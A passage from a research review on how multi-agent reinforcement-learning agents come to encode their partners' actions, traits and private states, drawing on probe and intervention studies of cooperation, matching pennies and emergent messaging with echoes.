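The next state depends on both players' actions, but the predictor receives only the agent's own action as a separate input. The hidden state therefore doesn't need to supply that action, but it can improve the prediction by encoding what the partner is about to do. The objective treats the two players differently as a result, even though it has no "self" or "partner" labels.

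When Zhang, Liang and colleagues removed the prediction objective, their agents performed worse with new partners. The researchers also found that the objective and the variety of partners encouraged the hidden state to represent the partner's actions and skill. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents encoded their partners' speeds without such an objective, so prediction can help agents represent their partners but isn't necessary.

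*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents in a game where they could cooperate or defect. The agents learned to cooperate when they trained against a mixture of other learning agents and simple fixed strategies, without being given the opponent's identity, which they had to infer. Training led to mutual defection if the researchers either gave the agent information identifying its opponent at the start of the game or removed the fixed strategies, so that it trained only against another learning agent.

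This suggests that agents learn to identify their opponents from behaviour when the opponents vary and nothing else reveals who they are. But defection only shows how an agent plays, and its hidden state could still encode a lot about its opponent.

Ostrow, Yang and Seo provide more direct evidence of such a code in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*. They trained a recurrent agent to play matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options and one player wins if the choices match. The agent faced 310 opponents from three classes, with a new opponent every 150 rounds. Its input contained only its own last choice and reward. A linear classifier could identify the opponent's class from the agent's hidden state with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50.

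When Ostrow and colleagues replaced the agent's code for one class of opponent with its code for another, its winnings dropped to the level of random play. They changed only directions in the hidden state that had no immediate effect on the agent's choice, so the damage must have come through later hidden states. Testing a random change of the same size would help rule out general damage. They compared only the rewards of this agent with those of untrained agents and agents trained against a single class of opponent. Their results therefore show that the agent had a code for its opponents, but not that varied training produced it.

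### Agents that exchange messages

An agent can also get information about another player from a message. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, designed a game in which each of two agents must act on both its own state and its partner's. They present it as a way to study structures that appear in theories of consciousness, but don't claim their agents are conscious. Even apart from that purpose, the experiments are useful because they show how a network keeps facts about two players separate.

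Each agent has a private state, s, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a number c that sets the context. Its own state appears in its input only at the first of ten steps, and its partner's state never appears. At each step, the agent sends one of seven tokens, one of which means silence, and chooses an action for each player's state. The correct actions at step t, counting from 0, are

own action = (s_own + c + t) mod 3

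partner action = (s_partner + c + t) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. Suppose c is 4, t is 3, the agent's own state is 1 and its partner's is 2. The sums are 8 and 9, so the correct actions are 2 and 0. An agent that mixed up the two states would get both wrong.

The researchers trained ten pairs of recurrent agents with separate weights. Linear probes read an agent's own state from its hidden state with 100% accuracy at every step. For the partner's state, accuracy was 33% at the first step, no better than guessing, and 99.9% by the third, after two rounds of messages. The reward depends equally on both states, so the probes can read the partner's state only later because the agent receives that information later.

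Separate probe scores can't show that a network keeps two players apart, but the agents' accuracy on the task provides a further check. An agent that remembered both states but not whose was whose would always be right when the states matched, which happens in a third of games. In the rest, it would have to guess which state was its own, and half its guesses would be right. Its accuracy on each action would therefore be at most 67%. The trained agents averaged 97.5% for their own action and 91.1% for the partner action. Without messages, their accuracy fell to 33% for the partner action but stayed at 97.5% for their own. The agents evidently acted on separate information about each player.

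Wu and Xiao also gave each agent an echo, a copy of the token it sent at the previous step. During later training, noise replaced the token with a random one 25% of the time, and agents received a small penalty for sending anything other than silence. An agent that remembers its intended message can compare it with the echo. If the two differ, its partner may have received the wrong information, and sending another message may be worthwhile.

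The agents learned to respond to corrupted echoes. They were 12 percentage points more likely to speak after one than after a clean echo, while their partners' behaviour hardly changed. The effect was positive in all ten runs but varied a lot, and in two runs the agents rarely spoke after a corrupted echo. A probe on the hidden state predicted with 93% accuracy whether noise had corrupted the previous message, compared with 75% for always answering "no". Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well and encoded both players' states just as clearly, but did not develop the response.

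Wu and Xiao emphasize another probe result. Probes of the hidden state identified the agent's intended token with 100% accuracy, but the token actually sent with only 75%. This is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the gap is unavoidable. The network computes its message directly from the hidden state, so the intended token should be readable there, and the noise is applied only afterwards.

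Their interventions are more informative. They trained agents with four kinds of feedback, then altered one player's token in the feedback and measured the change in the agent's probability of speaking at the next step, in percentage points:

| Feedback during training | Runs | Agent's own token altered | Partner's token altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's last token, in its own slot | 10 | +23.1 | −0.1 |
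| None | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| The agent's token from a different game | 10 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both players' last tokens, in random order | 5 | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The third row shows that an extra stream of tokens isn't enough. The feedback had the same statistics as a real echo but was unrelated to the current game, and the agents learned to ignore it.

The last row matters most for the distinction between self and other because its agents received both tokens without labels and in random order. To use its partner's token, an agent had to identify its own, which it could do by comparing both with its memory of what it had sent. A network therefore does not need a built-in input for "my message" to distinguish its own messages from its partner's. The label did make the distinction clearer, widening the gap between the two responses from 16.5 points to 23.2.

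In another variant, an agent's state sometimes changed after the agent had sent messages about the old one. If an echo mismatch followed, the agent could repeat its old message, copy the incorrect echo, or send the token for its new state. In the four runs where the researchers could tell these options apart, it chose the token for the new state with 99.9% probability. The response therefore depends on the agent's current state rather than just repeating its last message.

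The agents also responded less when a correction was less useful. The table shows what happened when the researchers forced a mismatch at different steps:

| Step of the mismatch | Increase in speaking | Benefit of the new message to the partner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 36 points | 25 points |
| Third | 16 points | 8 points |
| Fourth | 3 points | 1 point |

By the fourth step, the partner usually has the right state in memory already, so another message costs more than it is worth.

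Wu and Xiao's agents therefore remember their own state and their intended message, and can tell their own output from someone else's. The state has three possible values and the vocabulary has seven tokens, and these abilities require only memory and comparison.

### Comparing the possible causes

These studies suggest five conditions that could lead a network to encode other players, or to encode them differently from itself. Researchers have manipulated some of them directly, but often measured only behaviour:

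| Possible cause | Studies that changed it | What the change affected |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over the partner | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Probe scores for the partner's speed |
| Varied partners | Mon-Williams and colleagues; *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* | Probe scores in the first, cooperation in the second |
| Hidden information | *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*; Wu and Xiao | Cooperation in the first, responses to altered tokens in the second |
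| Memory | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Number of soups |
| Consequences that differ by player | None of these studies | Only inferred |

Influence has the strongest direct evidence, although it comes from one game and the comparison has the weaknesses described above. Influence may matter only because it makes the agent's best choice depend on the partner's speed. A researcher could test this by letting the agent assign tasks to partners who are each equally fast at both tasks, with some partners faster overall than others. The agent would still have influence, but the best assignment would no longer depend on the partner's speed. If the probes for speed then did much worse, that dependence would matter more than influence itself.

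Training with varied partners seems to matter for representing a partner's lasting traits, but not for facts that change during or between games. Wu and Xiao's agents trained with a single partner and still encoded its state almost perfectly, because that state varied from game to game. A partner's speed is a lasting trait, so an agent that always trains with the same partner sees no variation in speed to learn from.

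Training with one partner does cause other problems. Wu and Xiao's pairs developed private codes, and when the researchers combined agents from different pairs, messages did more harm than good in 51 of 90 cases. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports a similar weakness in agents that had trained only with near-perfect experts. These agents followed an expert along an incorrect route and repeated it after the expert left. The researchers suggest training with experts of varied quality, so that agents learn whom to follow, but did not test this.

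Hiding information encourages a network to infer facts that it would otherwise receive, but doesn't necessarily encourage it to separate self from other. It also affects timing, as the late arrival of the partner's state in Wu and Xiao's game shows. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a similar rise in the three-corridor game, where each agent's goal was private. A probe for the partner's goal started at chance and reached a score of 0.90 out of 1 by step five.

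According to the write-up of that experiment, the decodable goal could be a product of the two agents' shared weights instead of an inference from the partner's behaviour. Sharing weights can't reveal a private goal by itself, as the chance-level score at the start confirms. It could still make the inference easier, because the partner moves as the agent itself would with that goal. Retraining with separate weights would show how much sharing helps. Adding the decoded signal to the hidden state did not change the agent's route, so the signal also had little effect on play.

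Memory is better understood as a requirement in some games than as a cause of the separation. Wu and Xiao's agents needed it to retain their own state, but the landmark agents encoded something about their teammates' destinations without it. Having memory doesn't guarantee that a network encodes its partner, since the agents without influence had the same kind of memory as the agents in the full condition but encoded less about their partners.

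The remaining candidate, that facts about different players call for different actions, fits most of the evidence. Training on Wu and Xiao's game, which requires separate answers for the two players, produces separate codes, while Redman and colleagues' network, which did not need to distinguish its two agents, used nearly the same code for both. Jiang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they found that deleting the partner's position harmed only agents whose reward depended on the partner. That result shows that agents use information about a partner when the partner matters, but not that they separate the partner from themselves because the two call for different actions.

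A small change to Wu and Xiao's game would test the stronger claim. Instead of two actions, each agent would choose only one:

correct action = (s_own + s_partner + c + t) mod 3

The agents would still need to exchange messages, but which agent had which state would no longer matter. States of 0 and 2, 2 and 0, or 1 and 1 would all require the same action. After the first messages, a network could keep only the sum. If it did, the accuracy of probes for the agent's own state and for its partner's would fall from nearly 100% to 33%. If both stayed near 100%, the network would be separating the players even though the task didn't require it, and differing consequences could not be the main cause.
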